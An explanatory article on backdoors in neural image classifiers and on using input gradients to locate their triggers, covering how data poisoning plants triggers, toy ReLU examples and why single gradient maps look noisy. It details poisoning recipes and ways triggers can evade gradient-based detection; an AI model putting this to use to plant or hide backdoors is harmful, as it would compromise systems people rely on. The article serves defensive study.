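# Input gradients as a signal for locating backdoor triggers in neural networks

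## What are a backdoor trigger and an input gradient?

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. When the trigger is present, the model gives the output the attacker chose. For example, a face-recognition system might admit a stranger who wears a certain pair of glasses, or a sign classifier might read a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit sign. The model works as expected on other inputs, so its owner has no obvious place to look for the fault.

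The input gradient is one possible signal for locating a trigger. For each pixel of an image, it measures how fast the model's error would change if that pixel changed slightly. If the model's answer depends on the trigger, the gradient should be large where the trigger is. Researchers have tested this prediction on images and text.

### How poisoning plants a backdoor

An image classifier takes an image as a list of pixel values, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. The network's weights, often millions of them, determine how it computes the scores from the pixels. Training adjusts the weights on labelled examples to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability.

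An attacker who can alter the training examples can therefore alter what the network learns. In data poisoning, the attacker takes some images from one class (the base class), adds the trigger, labels them as the class the attacker wants the network to predict (the target class) and leaves them in the training set. The network can fit these mislabelled images only by learning to associate the trigger with the target class. In a clean-label variant, the attacker adds the trigger to images that already belong to the target class, so no label is wrong.

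*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave the first demonstration of a backdoor in a convolutional network, the standard design for images at the time. In its scenario, a user who lacks the computing power to train a network pays someone else to do it. The user specifies the architecture and accepts the returned weights if the network is accurate enough on validation images that the trainer has never seen. A dishonest trainer has to pass that test and still make the network produce his chosen output whenever the trigger appears. He cannot add a separate trigger detector because the user fixed the architecture, so the same weights must detect the trigger and perform the network's ordinary task.

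A network can learn a backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel or a small pattern as the trigger, placed in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the clean images. With the single pixel, they trained 90 networks, one for each way of turning one digit into another. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points over a network without a backdoor, which was 99.5% accurate, and at most 0.09% of triggered images did not get the attacker's label. Validation could not have caught the backdoor, because validation images carry no trigger. In a second experiment, on traffic signs, the backdoored networks classified more than 90% of stop signs with a small sticker as speed-limit signs. The team also photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it,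 and the network labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence.

An attacker can succeed with much less control than that trainer had. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes an attacker who knows neither the model nor the training data and can only add a few images to that data. About 50 poisoned images in a face-recognition set of around 600,000 were enough for an attack success rate (the share of triggered images that the network assigns to the target class) above 90%. Other experiments poison a much larger share of the data. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) tabulates published attacks that poison from 0.5% to 50% of it, with patches ranging from a single pixel to a quarter of the image.

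Those percentages refer to different things in different papers. For a defender who checks the training set class by class, the useful figure is the poisoned share ε, the fraction of images labelled as the target class that are poisoned. *Poison as a Cure* (Chan and Ong, 2019), which describes a defence built on input gradients, uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. In its example, 500 images, or 10% of one class, are relabelled as another. They make up 1% of the whole training set but about 9% of the images that then have the target label.

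### What a trigger can look like

Chan and Ong write the insertion of a trigger as a mixture of two images, computed separately for each pixel value *i*:

x′ᵢ = (1 − mᵢ) xᵢ + mᵢ pᵢ

Here x is the clean image, p is the trigger pattern, x′ is the triggered image, and m is a mask with values between 0 and 1 that sets how far the pattern replaces the original. If a pixel is 100 in the clean image and 250 in the pattern, it stays at 100 when m is 0, becomes 250 when m is 1, and becomes 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 250 = 130 when m is 0.2.

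Changing only the mask m in this formula produces quite different attacks. If m is 1 at one pixel and 0 everywhere else, the result is the single-dot trigger of *BadNets*. If m is 1 over a small block, the trigger is a patch, such as a sticker. If m is 0.2 over the whole image, the trigger is a faint overlay, like a second photograph at 20% opacity. Chen and colleagues had used the same arithmetic for their blended triggers, with a cartoon image or random noise as the pattern. They also combined the patch with blending. They blended a pair of sunglasses into the training faces at 20%, so that a person checking the data would struggle to notice, and then used the sunglasses at full strength to set off the backdoor. With 57 poisoned images, this still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

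Some later triggers do not fit the formula in any useful way. WaNet, the best-known warping attack, moves pixels along a fixed, smooth distortion field that people hardly notice, and adds nothing to the image. One could still write the result with m = 1 everywhere and p equal to the warped image, but then p is different for every x. SSBA uses input-specific triggers. As Abad and colleagues describe it, a second network hides a string chosen by the attacker in each image, as a faint perturbation that differs from image to image. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that many older defences cope with reusable patches but struggle with triggers of this kind. Gradient methods that look for one shared pattern or one small bright region are likely to struggle too, since these triggers need not have either.

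### The input gradient

Consider a toy classifier for images of three pixels, with two classes and these scores:

cat = 2x₁ + x₂
dog = x₂ + 3x₃

The clean image (0.8, 0.5, 0) scores 2.1 for cat and 0.5 for dog. The trigger is a bright third pixel. The triggered image (0.8, 0.5, 1) scores 2.1 for cat and 3.5 for dog, so the prediction changes from cat to dog. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For the triggered image, it gives dog 0.80 and cat 0.20. The loss is the negative logarithm of the supplied label's probability, so the loss for the label "dog" is 0.22.

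Raise the third pixel by 0.01 and this loss falls by about 0.0059, which is a rate of −0.59. That rate is the third entry of the input gradient, and the other entries come from the other pixels in the same way. Nobody computes them by nudging pixels one at a time: back-propagation, the procedure that runs a network's calculation in reverse, delivers all of them in one pass. The gradients at the triggered image are:

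| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 (trigger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the cat score | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient of the dog score | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient of the loss, label "dog" | 0.40 | 0 | −0.59 |
| Gradient of the loss, label "cat" | −1.60 | 0 | 2.41 |

Drawing the absolute values in any of the last three rows as brightness gives a gradient map (or saliency map) on which the trigger is the brightest pixel. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced such maps for deep image classifiers. For colour images, it used the largest of the three colour channels' absolute values at each pixel.

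They used the gradient of a single class score, whereas Chan and Ong use the gradient of the loss. The two can differ. In the toy classifier, the second pixel raises both scores equally, so it has a gradient of 1 in each score but no effect on the choice between cat and dog. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) shows that this problem is general. Adding the same function of the image to every class score can change the gradient of each score to anything, but it leaves the probabilities unchanged because softmax depends only on differences between scores. If 5x₂ is added to both scores in the toy classifier, the second pixel's score gradient becomes 6, larger than the trigger's, although every prediction stays the same. The second pixel's loss gradient remains 0. Loss gradients can also be manipulated, since Srinivas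 and Fleuret show that two models can have nearly the same loss values but very different loss gradients.

The loss gradient depends on the label, which someone must choose. In the toy case, both labels give the same pattern, but it is four times larger for "cat" than for "dog" because the gradient scales with the probability the network gives to the other class. If the network gave "dog" a probability of 99.9%, the loss gradient for that label would be almost zero. With more than two classes, the label changes the pattern as well as the size.

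An input gradient is taken with respect to the image, with the weights held fixed. Training instead holds the images fixed, differentiates the loss with respect to the weights, and then updates the weights. The toy classifier shows how this weight gradient creates the backdoor. For the triggered image labelled "dog", the weight that joins the third pixel to the dog score has a gradient of −0.20, so a training step increases it. When the third pixel is 0, as in the clean images, that weight's gradient is 0, so the clean data doesn't counteract the increase. A corner that is always dark in clean images, as in MNIST, is therefore an ideal spot for a trigger.

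The toy example is misleading in one respect. Its scores are linear, so their gradients are the same for every image, and the gradient of the dog score would reveal the third pixel even on a clean cat image. In a deep network, the gradient varies from image to image because each image activates a different set of hidden units. Simonyan and colleagues therefore use the gradient as a linear approximation that holds only near the given image.

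### What "finding the trigger" can mean

Papers on this subject use similar words for three different tasks. The first is to identify which pixels of a given image belong to the trigger, which in the formula means estimating where m is above zero. The second is to recover the pattern p, so that one could draw it or add it to other images. The third is to decide whether a model has a backdoor at all.

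Detecting a backdoor, locating its trigger in an image, and recovering the trigger's pattern are separate tasks, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others. Every image has some pixel with the largest gradient, whether or not the network is backdoored, so a bright spot on a gradient map does not prove that the network has a backdoor. An overlay that covers the whole image evenly has no particular location to mark, but it still has a pattern to recover. A defender might also establish that a model is backdoored, say from unusual statistics of its weights, and still not know what the trigger looks like.

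A defender's options depend on what they can access. To compute an input gradient directly, they need the network's weights, because back-propagation uses them; being able to query the model over the internet is not enough. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) sorts defences by whether they work on the training dataset, the data arriving at run time, or the model.

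A defender with the poisoned training set is in the best position and can attempt all three tasks. He has many triggered images mixed with clean images that have the same target label. He does not know which are which, but he can look for a pattern that only some of the images in the class share. Finding one gives him evidence of a backdoor and lets him mark the images that contain it. Chan and Ong work in this situation, without knowing the target class, the base class or the poisoned share, and without a verified clean set. Access to the training set is less useful if the attacker changed the weights directly, because such attacks may leave no trace in the training data, as Abbasi and colleagues warn.

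At run time the defender may have just one suspicious input. Marking is the task that suits this situation, and it has to be quick. Guo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. A plain gradient map is fast enough because it takes only one backward pass. If the trigger is an opaque patch, the marked region contains the pattern itself, so the defender can also cut it out and paste it onto some clean images. If the model then puts them all in the same class, that is good evidence that it has a backdoor. With a faint overlay, the defender cannot separate x from p using a single image, which contains only their mixture.

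The user in *BadNets* had neither of these things. Like anyone who downloads a network from a public repository, he had a finished model and some clean images. Retraining the model for a new task may not remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for American traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish ones, accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger. This defender cannot mark a trigger because none of his images has one. He can still try to decide whether the model is backdoored and to recover a pattern, usually by trigger inversion, which uses repeated gradient steps to search for a small pattern that makes the model assign many clean images to one class.

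## Why might the gradient be large where the trigger sits?

Unlike the linear cat-and-dog classifier, a deep network can have hidden units that are off for clean images and that a trigger switches on. The argument for expecting a large gradient at the trigger depends on this switching and is easiest to follow in a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs).

### A ReLU network is linear in pieces

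A hidden unit, or neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, then adds the products and a constant, the bias, to get its pre-activation *a*. An activation function turns *a* into the unit's output. The ReLU activation function, g(a) = max(0, a), leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its derivative g′(a) is therefore 1 when *a* is positive (the unit is on) and 0 when *a* is negative (the unit is off).

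The activation pattern of an image is the list of which units are on and which are off. While the pattern stays the same, the whole network is linear: a unit that is on passes its total straight through, and one could delete a unit that is off without changing anything. Take a network with one hidden layer, where wᵢⱼ is the weight from pixel *i* to unit *j*, bⱼ is the unit's bias, vⱼ is the weight from unit *j* to the score, and sⱼ is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Then

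score = Σⱼ vⱼ sⱼ (Σᵢ wᵢⱼ xᵢ + bⱼ)

and the gradient of the score at pixel *i* is

∂score/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ vⱼ

Each term in this sum belongs to one path from the pixel, through a unit, to the score. The path contributes the product of its weights if the unit is on and nothing if it is off. In a deeper network, a path goes through several units and contributes only if all of them are on. The gradient of the score stays constant as the image changes until a unit switches on or off, which adds or removes paths and makes the gradient jump.

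Chan and Ong write the same thing for the loss E. A pixel can affect the loss only through the pre-activations of the first hidden layer, and raising pixel *i* slightly raises the pre-activation of unit *j* by wᵢⱼ times as much. Write δⱼ for the derivative of the loss with respect to that pre-activation. The chain rule gives

∂E/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ δⱼ

Unit *j* in turn affects the loss only through the units *l* of the next layer, which it reaches by weights vⱼₗ, and only if it is on:

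δⱼ = g′(aⱼ) Σₗ vⱼₗ δₗ

Substituting the second line into the first gives their Proposition 4.1:

∂E/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ g′(aⱼ) Σₗ vⱼₗ δₗ

This is ordinary back-propagation, written out for the first layer. It holds for any such network, backdoored or not, so it can't by itself explain why the gradient would be large at the trigger.

Chan and Ong hypothesize that a backdoored network contains trigger neurons, which are on only when the trigger is present and have much larger weights than the other neurons. They expect large weights because a triggered image still contains everything that identified it as the base class. In a triggered photograph of a ship, for example, the trigger neurons have to outweigh all the neurons that respond to ships. If the hypothesis is right, the formula gives a large gradient at the trigger's pixels on a triggered image, because the paths from those pixels are open and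 have large weights. On a clean image, g′ is 0 for the trigger neurons, so those paths contribute nothing.

### A three-neuron backdoor

Chan and Ong illustrate this with a classifier small enough to check by hand. They leave most quantities as symbols, and the numbers below satisfy their conditions.

Each input has 101 values and belongs to class −1 or class +1. The trigger will go in the value x₁, which in clean data is independent of the class and has mean 0 and variance 1. The other 100 values, the ordinary features, also have variance 1, but their mean is −0.3 in class −1 and +0.3 in class +1. A single ordinary feature predicts the class poorly, but the average of all 100 has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so its sign gives the right class 99.87% of the time.

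Two ordinary neurons can compute that average. One has incoming weights of −1/100 and an outgoing weight of −1, and the other has incoming weights of 1/100 and an outgoing weight of 1. Exactly one is on at a time, and in both cases the output equals the average. The sign of the output is the prediction.

The attacker takes inputs from class −1, sets x₁ to 5 and labels them +1. To fit them, the network needs a third neuron, which has an incoming weight of 1/100 from x₁, no weight from the ordinary features, and a bias of −3/100. It is on only when x₁ exceeds 3, which happens in about 0.13% of clean inputs. At x₁ = 5 its pre-activation is (5 − 3)/100 = 0.02. Without this neuron, the output for a typical triggered input is −0.3, so the outgoing weight must exceed 0.3/0.02 = 15 to make the output positive. An outgoing weight of 30 adds 0.6, which raises the output to +0.3.

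| Input | Neurons that are on | Output | Gradient at x₁ | Gradient at each ordinary feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, class −1 | first ordinary | −0.3 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Clean, class +1 | second ordinary | +0.3 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Triggered, from class −1 | first ordinary, trigger | +0.3 | 0.3 | 0.01 |

The table shows gradients of the output, each calculated as a product along a path: 1/100 × 30 = 0.3 for the trigger, and (−1/100) × (−1) = 0.01 for an ordinary feature. Chan and Ong take the derivative of the loss with respect to the output to be +1 or −1, so the loss gradients have the same magnitudes. A different loss would multiply every entry by the same factor, so the ratio would stay 30 to 1.

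The contrast grows with the number of ordinary features. With 3,072 features, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 photograph, class means of ±0.054 would give the same clean accuracy. The trigger neuron's outgoing weight would then have to exceed 83, and the gradient at the trigger would be more than 83 times the gradient elsewhere. Chan and Ong didn't see such a clear contrast in a real network, where single gradients were too noisy to show the trigger.

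### Weak points in the argument

The claim about large weights fails as stated, because a network's weights can change without changing its function. For any positive number *c*, max(0, c·a) equals c·max(0, a), so one can multiply a ReLU's incoming weights and bias by *c*, divide its outgoing weights by *c*, and get the same network function. Doing this to the trigger neuron with *c* = 100 makes its incoming weight 1, its bias −3 and its outgoing weight 0.3. The outgoing weight is now smaller than the 1 of the ordinary neurons, but the gradient at x₁ is still 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. The gradient depends only on the product of the weights along the path, and no such rescaling can change that product because it is the slope of the output.

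A backdoored network may have no conspicuously large weights. Training often includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which is smallest when a neuron's product is split evenly between its incoming and outgoing sides. Leaving the biases aside, the trigger neuron in the example would have about 0.55 on each side. Each ordinary neuron would have an outgoing weight of about 0.32 and incoming weights with a combined length of about 0.32. The trigger neuron's outgoing weight would then be 1.7 times as large as an ordinary neuron's, but the gradient at the trigger would still be 30 times as large as at an ordinary feature.

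There is also little empirical evidence for large weights. Chan and Ong write that other poisoning studies have observed them, but their appendix has the placeholder "(cite papers)" instead of references. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021) give more definite evidence about the final layer in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*. They found that in backdoored networks, the weights leading to the target class often had a clearly different distribution from the weights leading to other classes. They did not find this in clean networks. Rescaling one hidden unit multiplies its weights to all classes by the same factor, so it cannot change which class gets the largest weight from that unit. But a final-layer weight is only the last weight on a path from the trigger's pixels to the output, and the result does not show that the product of the weights along such paths is large.

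Trigger size is a more practical difficulty. If the attacker sets *k* input values to 5 instead of setting only one, and the trigger neuron responds to their average, the trigger still adds 0.6 to the output, but the gradient at each value falls to 0.3/*k*. At *k* = 30 the gradient is 0.01, the same as at an ordinary feature, so the trigger no longer stands out. The gradient could be even smaller. An average over many values varies less in clean data than a single value does, so the neuron can have a lower threshold and a gentler slope without switching on by accident.

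Faintness has the opposite effect, since a trigger that changes each pixel less needs a steeper slope to change the output by the same amount. For the two kinds of trigger that Chan and Ong tested on CIFAR-10, size has a much larger effect than faintness. A one-pixel dot changes three colour values, while an overlay at 20% opacity changes all 3,072, each by a fifth as much as an opaque trigger would. If the response is linear and the pixels share it equally, the gradient per value is about 200 times smaller for the overlay. The length of the whole gradient vector falls more slowly, as 1/√*k* in the example above, so a method that compares entire gradients loses less of the signal than one that looks for the pixel with the largest gradient.

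A trigger can also work perfectly when the gradient at the triggered image is zero. Suppose we double the trigger neuron's outgoing weight to 60 and add a fourth neuron with the same incoming weight, a threshold of 4 and an outgoing weight of −60. The output rises by 0.6 as x₁ goes from 3 to 4, then stays level because the two neurons' slopes cancel. At x₁ = 5 the backdoor succeeds exactly as often as before, but the gradient at x₁ is zero. A working trigger guarantees a steep slope somewhere between the clean image and the triggered one, but not necessarily at the triggered image, where a defender would take the gradient.

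### Do trained networks contain trigger neurons?

Chan and Ong chose the weights of their classifier by hand. Their example proves that a small ReLU network can implement a backdoor this way, but it does not show whether training would produce the same solution.

Some theory suggests that training does find something similar. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, study a model with a single nonlinear neuron, which squares its pre-activation instead of applying a ReLU:

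f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

The clean data form two Gaussian clusters, one per class. The attacker shifts part of one class along a trigger direction and relabels it. If the neuron's direction *u* is perpendicular to the trigger, fitting the model sets β to exactly zero, so the neuron drops out. The more *u* overlaps with the trigger, the more strongly the poisoned data activate the neuron. Seddik and Seddik assume the greatest possible overlap in their main results. When they trained all the parameters together by gradient descent, the overlap was between 0.6 and 0.95 of that maximum.

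The gradient of this model is w + β(u·x)u. On a triggered input u·x is large, so the gradient has a large component along *u*. On clean inputs that component is usually smaller, though the model has no ReLU to set it to zero. The direction with the greatest overlap is the trigger corrected for correlations in the data. When neighbouring pixels are correlated, as they are in photographs, this direction can be nonzero at pixels outside the trigger, so the gradient could extend past the trigger's edges and get its colours wrong.

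The best direct evidence comes from Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*. They treat each channel of a convolutional network as a neuron, where a channel applies one filter at every position in the image. A backdoored network has a high loss for the correct label on triggered images, and they call a neuron a trigger neuron if deleting it lowers that loss by more than a set threshold. In a ResNet-18 (a common 18-layer image network) trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 images, they recorded each channel's largest pre-activation on 1,000 images with and without the trigger. The two distributions were nearly identical in ordinary neurons but formed two separate peaks in trigger neurons.

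Zheng and colleagues then looked for neurons with unusual distributions over the poisoned training set and deleted them. With *BadNets* patches, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 0.86%, while clean accuracy barely changed, from 93.86% to 93.88%. The success rate fell from 99.62% to 2.24% for blended triggers and from 99.67% to 2.80% for WaNet's warps. Deletion worked less well against a trigger made to look like a reflection in glass, with 8.90% of attacks still succeeding on CIFAR-10 and 17.07% on the larger Tiny-ImageNet. In most of these networks, the backdoor depended on a set of neurons that contributed little to clean accuracy.

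Zheng and colleagues assume that the network has at least one neuron whose removal would weaken the backdoor. They also assume that each neuron's pre-activations follow a mixture of two bell curves, one for clean and one for triggered images, whose means differ noticeably only in trigger neurons. They base this second assumption on observation and state that their methods work only when it holds.

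Chan and Ong's argument needs more than these two assumptions. Two separate peaks show that a neuron responds differently to triggered images, but the argument about gradients works only if the neuron is off for clean ones. If the clean peak were at 0.2 and the triggered peak at 0.8, the neuron would be on in both cases, and its paths would contribute to both gradients. The WaNet result also shows that a network can have clear trigger neurons even when its trigger has no particular location.

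How concentrated the backdoor is also depends on the attack. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, measured ten attacks, using ResNet-18 for the main comparison. Patches and blended triggers left large footprints in the network's parameters, with identifiable channels that were unusually sensitive to the trigger or unusually influential. Clean-label attacks left small footprints. One of them, Grond, does so because its optimisation includes hiding the backdoor in the parameters. Tajalli and colleagues also propose a measure that multiplies a channel's response to the trigger by its influence on later layers. The rescaling argument also supports combining the two factors, since either alone can mislead.

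### Trigger regions as hyperplanes

Another explanation starts from the geometry of triggered images. An opaque patch replaces certain pixels with fixed values. In the three-pixel toy example, where the trigger set the third pixel to 1, every triggered image lies in the plane x₃ = 1. *Training with More Confidence* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2022) proves that if every input with the trigger gets the target label and no other trigger works, this plane is the network's only backdoor region. The paper calls the region a hyperplane, which is strictly correct only when the trigger fixes a single value. A patch that fixes *k* values imposes *k* linear conditions, so the region for a larger patch has fewer dimensions.

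Wang and colleagues use the theorem to design a training method that resists backdoors, but it is also relevant to gradients. Starting from an image in the plane, only a change to the trigger's pixels can alter the label, because changing the other pixels leaves the image in the plane. This agrees with Chan and Ong's conclusion about which pixels matter, and it doesn't depend on assumptions about individual neurons or the size of their weights.

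The proof makes demanding assumptions. It requires a mask of zeros and ones, which excludes overlays. Blending every image with the same photograph at 20% opacity shrinks and shifts the space of images but does not reduce its dimension. The proof also assumes perfect success and a unique trigger, which Wang and colleagues concede are hard to achieve in practice. With continuous pixel values, a unique trigger is impossible if the target class wins by any margin. A network's scores change continuously, so a slightly different trigger must also work, and the region where the backdoor works has some thickness.

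The thickness of the region affects the gradient. If a trigger value of 5 works but values well above and well below it fail, the target class's advantage must rise and then fall as the value increases, so its slope at the trigger could be positive, negative or zero. The three-neuron classifier avoids this problem only because its trigger is not unique, and x₁ = 6 works even better than 5. A trigger at the brightest possible pixel value also avoids it, since no higher values exist.

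Wang and colleagues return to ReLUs to explain how a network with nonlinear activations can have such a flat region. If the trigger pushes a layer's pre-activations onto the same side of zero, the layer is linear for triggered images. In a backdoored ResNet-18, they found that the trigger neurons were on when the trigger was present. However, they had trained this network with a technique that confines the backdoor to selected neurons, so we can't infer from this result how often ordinary poisoning has the same effect. In a two-dimensional experiment that is closer to a real attack, they poisoned a small ReLU network that sorts points into five clusters, using a trigger that sets the second coordinate to 0.6. As the poisoning rate rose from 7.5% to 15%, the region that the network assigned to the target class looked more like the predicted line.

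A warping trigger doesn't set pixels to fixed values, so the triggered images don't lie on a common hyperplane in pixel space. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) places the hyperplane in the network's hidden features instead, where triggered inputs have nearly the same values in a subset of features selected by a mask. If that is right, the argument for a large gradient applies to those features. The gradient with respect to the pixels would spread over whatever parts of each image produce those features, and those parts could differ between images.

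## Why does a single gradient look like noise, and what does smoothing do?

A backdoored network should have a large gradient at the trigger, but Chan and Ong could not see the trigger when they plotted the gradients of individual CIFAR-10 images. Their examples come from a network whose backdoor makes it classify cats as dogs when a faint second photograph covers the image. They plotted the positive and negative gradient values separately for randomly chosen poisoned and clean images, but showed no such plots for the one-pixel dot trigger.

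Their other measurements show how weak the signal is. They combined many gradients into one direction that the poisoned images share, then computed the cosine between that direction and each poisoned image's gradient. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. For the nine overlay triggers, the average cosine ranged from 0.09 to 0.35, even with the most favourable loss label. The squared cosine is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies along the shared direction, which is roughly 12% for a cosine of 0.35. For the nine dots, the averages ranged from 0.28 to 0.83. The highest average corresponds to a share of about 69%, so some of the dots might have been visible in a single gradient.

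### Units that switch between similar images

The gradient of a ReLU network jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, and a deep network has many units that can switch. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) isolated this effect in networks with random weights, one input number, one output number and 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer. They plotted the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the gradient drifted like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, and the gradients at neighbouring inputs were almost unrelated.

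Counting paths explains why depth matters. Suppose that each of two images switches on half the units in every layer and that a quarter of the units are on for both, as if coin flips had decided. With random weights, different paths are uncorrelated, so the two gradients have in common only the paths that are open for both images. In a network with L layers of N units, (N/2)ᴸ paths are open for each image and (N/4)ᴸ for both. The correlation between the two gradients is therefore

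(N/4)ᴸ / (N/2)ᴸ = 1/2ᴸ

which is already below a thousandth at ten layers. Two nearly identical images agree on far more than half their units, but small disagreements compound in the same way. If 95% of the units that are on for one image are also on for the other, the correlation is 0.95ᴸ, or 0.36 at 20 layers.

Residual networks (ResNets) are less affected because they have skip connections, which carry a signal past a block of layers without sending it through any ReLU. Balduzzi and colleagues show that with batch normalization, a standard rescaling of each layer's values, the correlation in a ResNet falls only as about 1/√L. They also computed gradients for batches of 256 CIFAR-10 photographs. Groups of images with similar gradients were easy to see in two-layer networks and disappeared as the plain networks got deeper, but were still visible in a 50-layer ResNet.

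Their analysis applies to untrained networks, and they expect training to reduce the effect. Chan and Ong mostly used a ResNet-18, which is both trained and residual, so its gradients should be less shattered than the 1/2ᴸ rule suggests. Trained networks still show the problem, however. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) moved gradually from one photograph to a slightly noisier copy that looked the same to a person. The classifier labelled every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives of the class score with respect to one pixel's red, green and blue values changed sharply, even relative to the largest value in the whole gradient. This example covers only one pixel in one image, and they call their explanation of noisy maps a conjecture.

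### Gradient that ordinary features carry

Smilkov and colleagues also consider the possibility that the scattered bright pixels faithfully show what the network uses. This must be at least partly true for a triggered image, because a ship with a trigger still has a hull and a waterline, and the network's scores still depend on them. Unlike the jumps from switching units, this part of the gradient is accurate, but it makes the trigger harder to find.

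It matters most for overlays, whose gradient overlaps with that of the ordinary features all over the map. A dot's gradient is easier to tell apart, but capping the map's values can remove this advantage. Smilkov and colleagues found that a few pixels often have far larger gradients than the rest and can make the rest of the map look almost black, so they cap the values at the 99th percentile. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so about ten reach the cap, and a one-pixel trigger would look no brighter than the other nine.

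### Saturation and the choice of label

A function saturates when it stops responding to further changes in its input. The loss of a confident classifier does this because the probability of the predicted class can't rise much above 0.999. To see the effect on the gradient, write sₖ for the score of class *k*, pₖ for its softmax probability, *y* for the label supplied to the loss, and ∇ for the gradient with respect to the image. The loss is

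E = −log p_y = log Σₖ exp(sₖ) − s_y

and its gradient is

∇E = Σₖ pₖ ∇sₖ − ∇s_y = Σₖ≠y pₖ (∇sₖ − ∇s_y)

The last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1. The loss gradient is therefore a sum of contrasts between the supplied label and every other class, each weighted by the other class's probability.

Suppose a backdoor turns ships into frogs, and a triggered ship gets the probabilities frog 0.999, ship 0.0005 and cat 0.0005. With "frog" as the label, the gradient is

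0.0005 (∇s_ship − ∇s_frog) + 0.0005 (∇s_cat − ∇s_frog)

Its weights add up to only 0.001, and half of that goes to the contrast between frogs and cats, which has nothing to do with the attack. With "ship" as the label, the gradient is

0.999 (∇s_frog − ∇s_ship) + 0.0005 (∇s_cat − ∇s_ship)

This is about a thousand times larger, and nearly all of it contrasts the target class with the base class.

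In an invented example with three pixels, the trigger pixel has a gradient of 2 for the frog score, −2 for the ship score and 0 for the cat score. A pixel on the ship's hull has a gradient of 1 for the ship score and 0 for the other two. A pixel where a cat's fur would appear has a gradient of 3 for the cat score and 0 for the other two.

| Label in the loss | Gradient at trigger, hull, fur | Length | Gradient scaled to length 1 |
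|---|---|---|---|
| Frog (target) | −0.0030, 0.0005, 0.0015 | 0.0034 | −0.88, 0.15, 0.44 |
| Ship (base) | 4.00, −1.00, 0.00 | 4.12 | 0.97, −0.24, 0.00 |
| Cat (neither) | 2.00, 0.00, −3.00 | 3.60 | 0.55, 0.00, −0.83 |

Chan and Ong scale every gradient to length 1 before combining them. This removes the thousandfold difference in size, which would otherwise give the most confidently classified images almost no influence. Scaling doesn't change a gradient's direction, so the fur pixel remains prominent when the label is "frog". A label that is neither the target nor the base class gives a large gradient with the wrong contrast, and in this example the fur pixel outweighs the trigger.

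Chan and Ong do not derive the advantage of the base label, but they reason that a poisoned image differs from other images of its base class mainly in the trigger, so changing the trigger is the easiest way back to that class. In their experiments, using the base label did make poisoned images easier to find. The derivation shows that the advantage also depends on which classes come second and third. If the trigger had raised the frog score equally against every other class, and ordinary features had mattered little, the two directions would have been nearly opposite and equally useful. Using the base label also cannot remove ordinary features that distinguish ships from frogs, such as the hull pixel in the table.

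A class score can also saturate, which damages a map more than softmax saturation does. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-ReLU example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat, so the gradient at *x* = 2 is zero. When softmax saturates, a given contrast shrinks by the same factor at every pixel, so its map looks the same after rescaling. When the score stops responding to the trigger, only the trigger's gradient disappears, and rescaling makes whatever is left look important. The four-neuron classifier has this problem because its output stops rising before the trigger reaches its full value.

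### Is the function flatter around triggered images?

One might expect triggered images to be close to the edge of the target class, since apart from the trigger they look like members of another class. Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Smoothing*, found the reverse. They added random noise to a test image, typically 250 times, and recorded the class that the network predicted each time. They then computed the entropy

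W = −Σₖ qₖ log qₖ

where qₖ is the share of noisy copies assigned to class *k*. W is 0 if every copy gets the same class and 0.69 if the copies split evenly between two classes.

Their triggers were small patterns in the lower right corner. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, they used small convolutional networks that classified about 90% of clean images correctly and assigned 99% of triggered images to the attacker's class. W was much lower around triggered images than around clean ones, particularly when the noise was weak. A pattern absent from the training data did not have this effect. W was also lower for backdoors that worked more reliably. The correlation between W and the backdoor's success was −0.58 over 79 cases on Fashion-MNIST, and −0.77 over 17 cases on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18.

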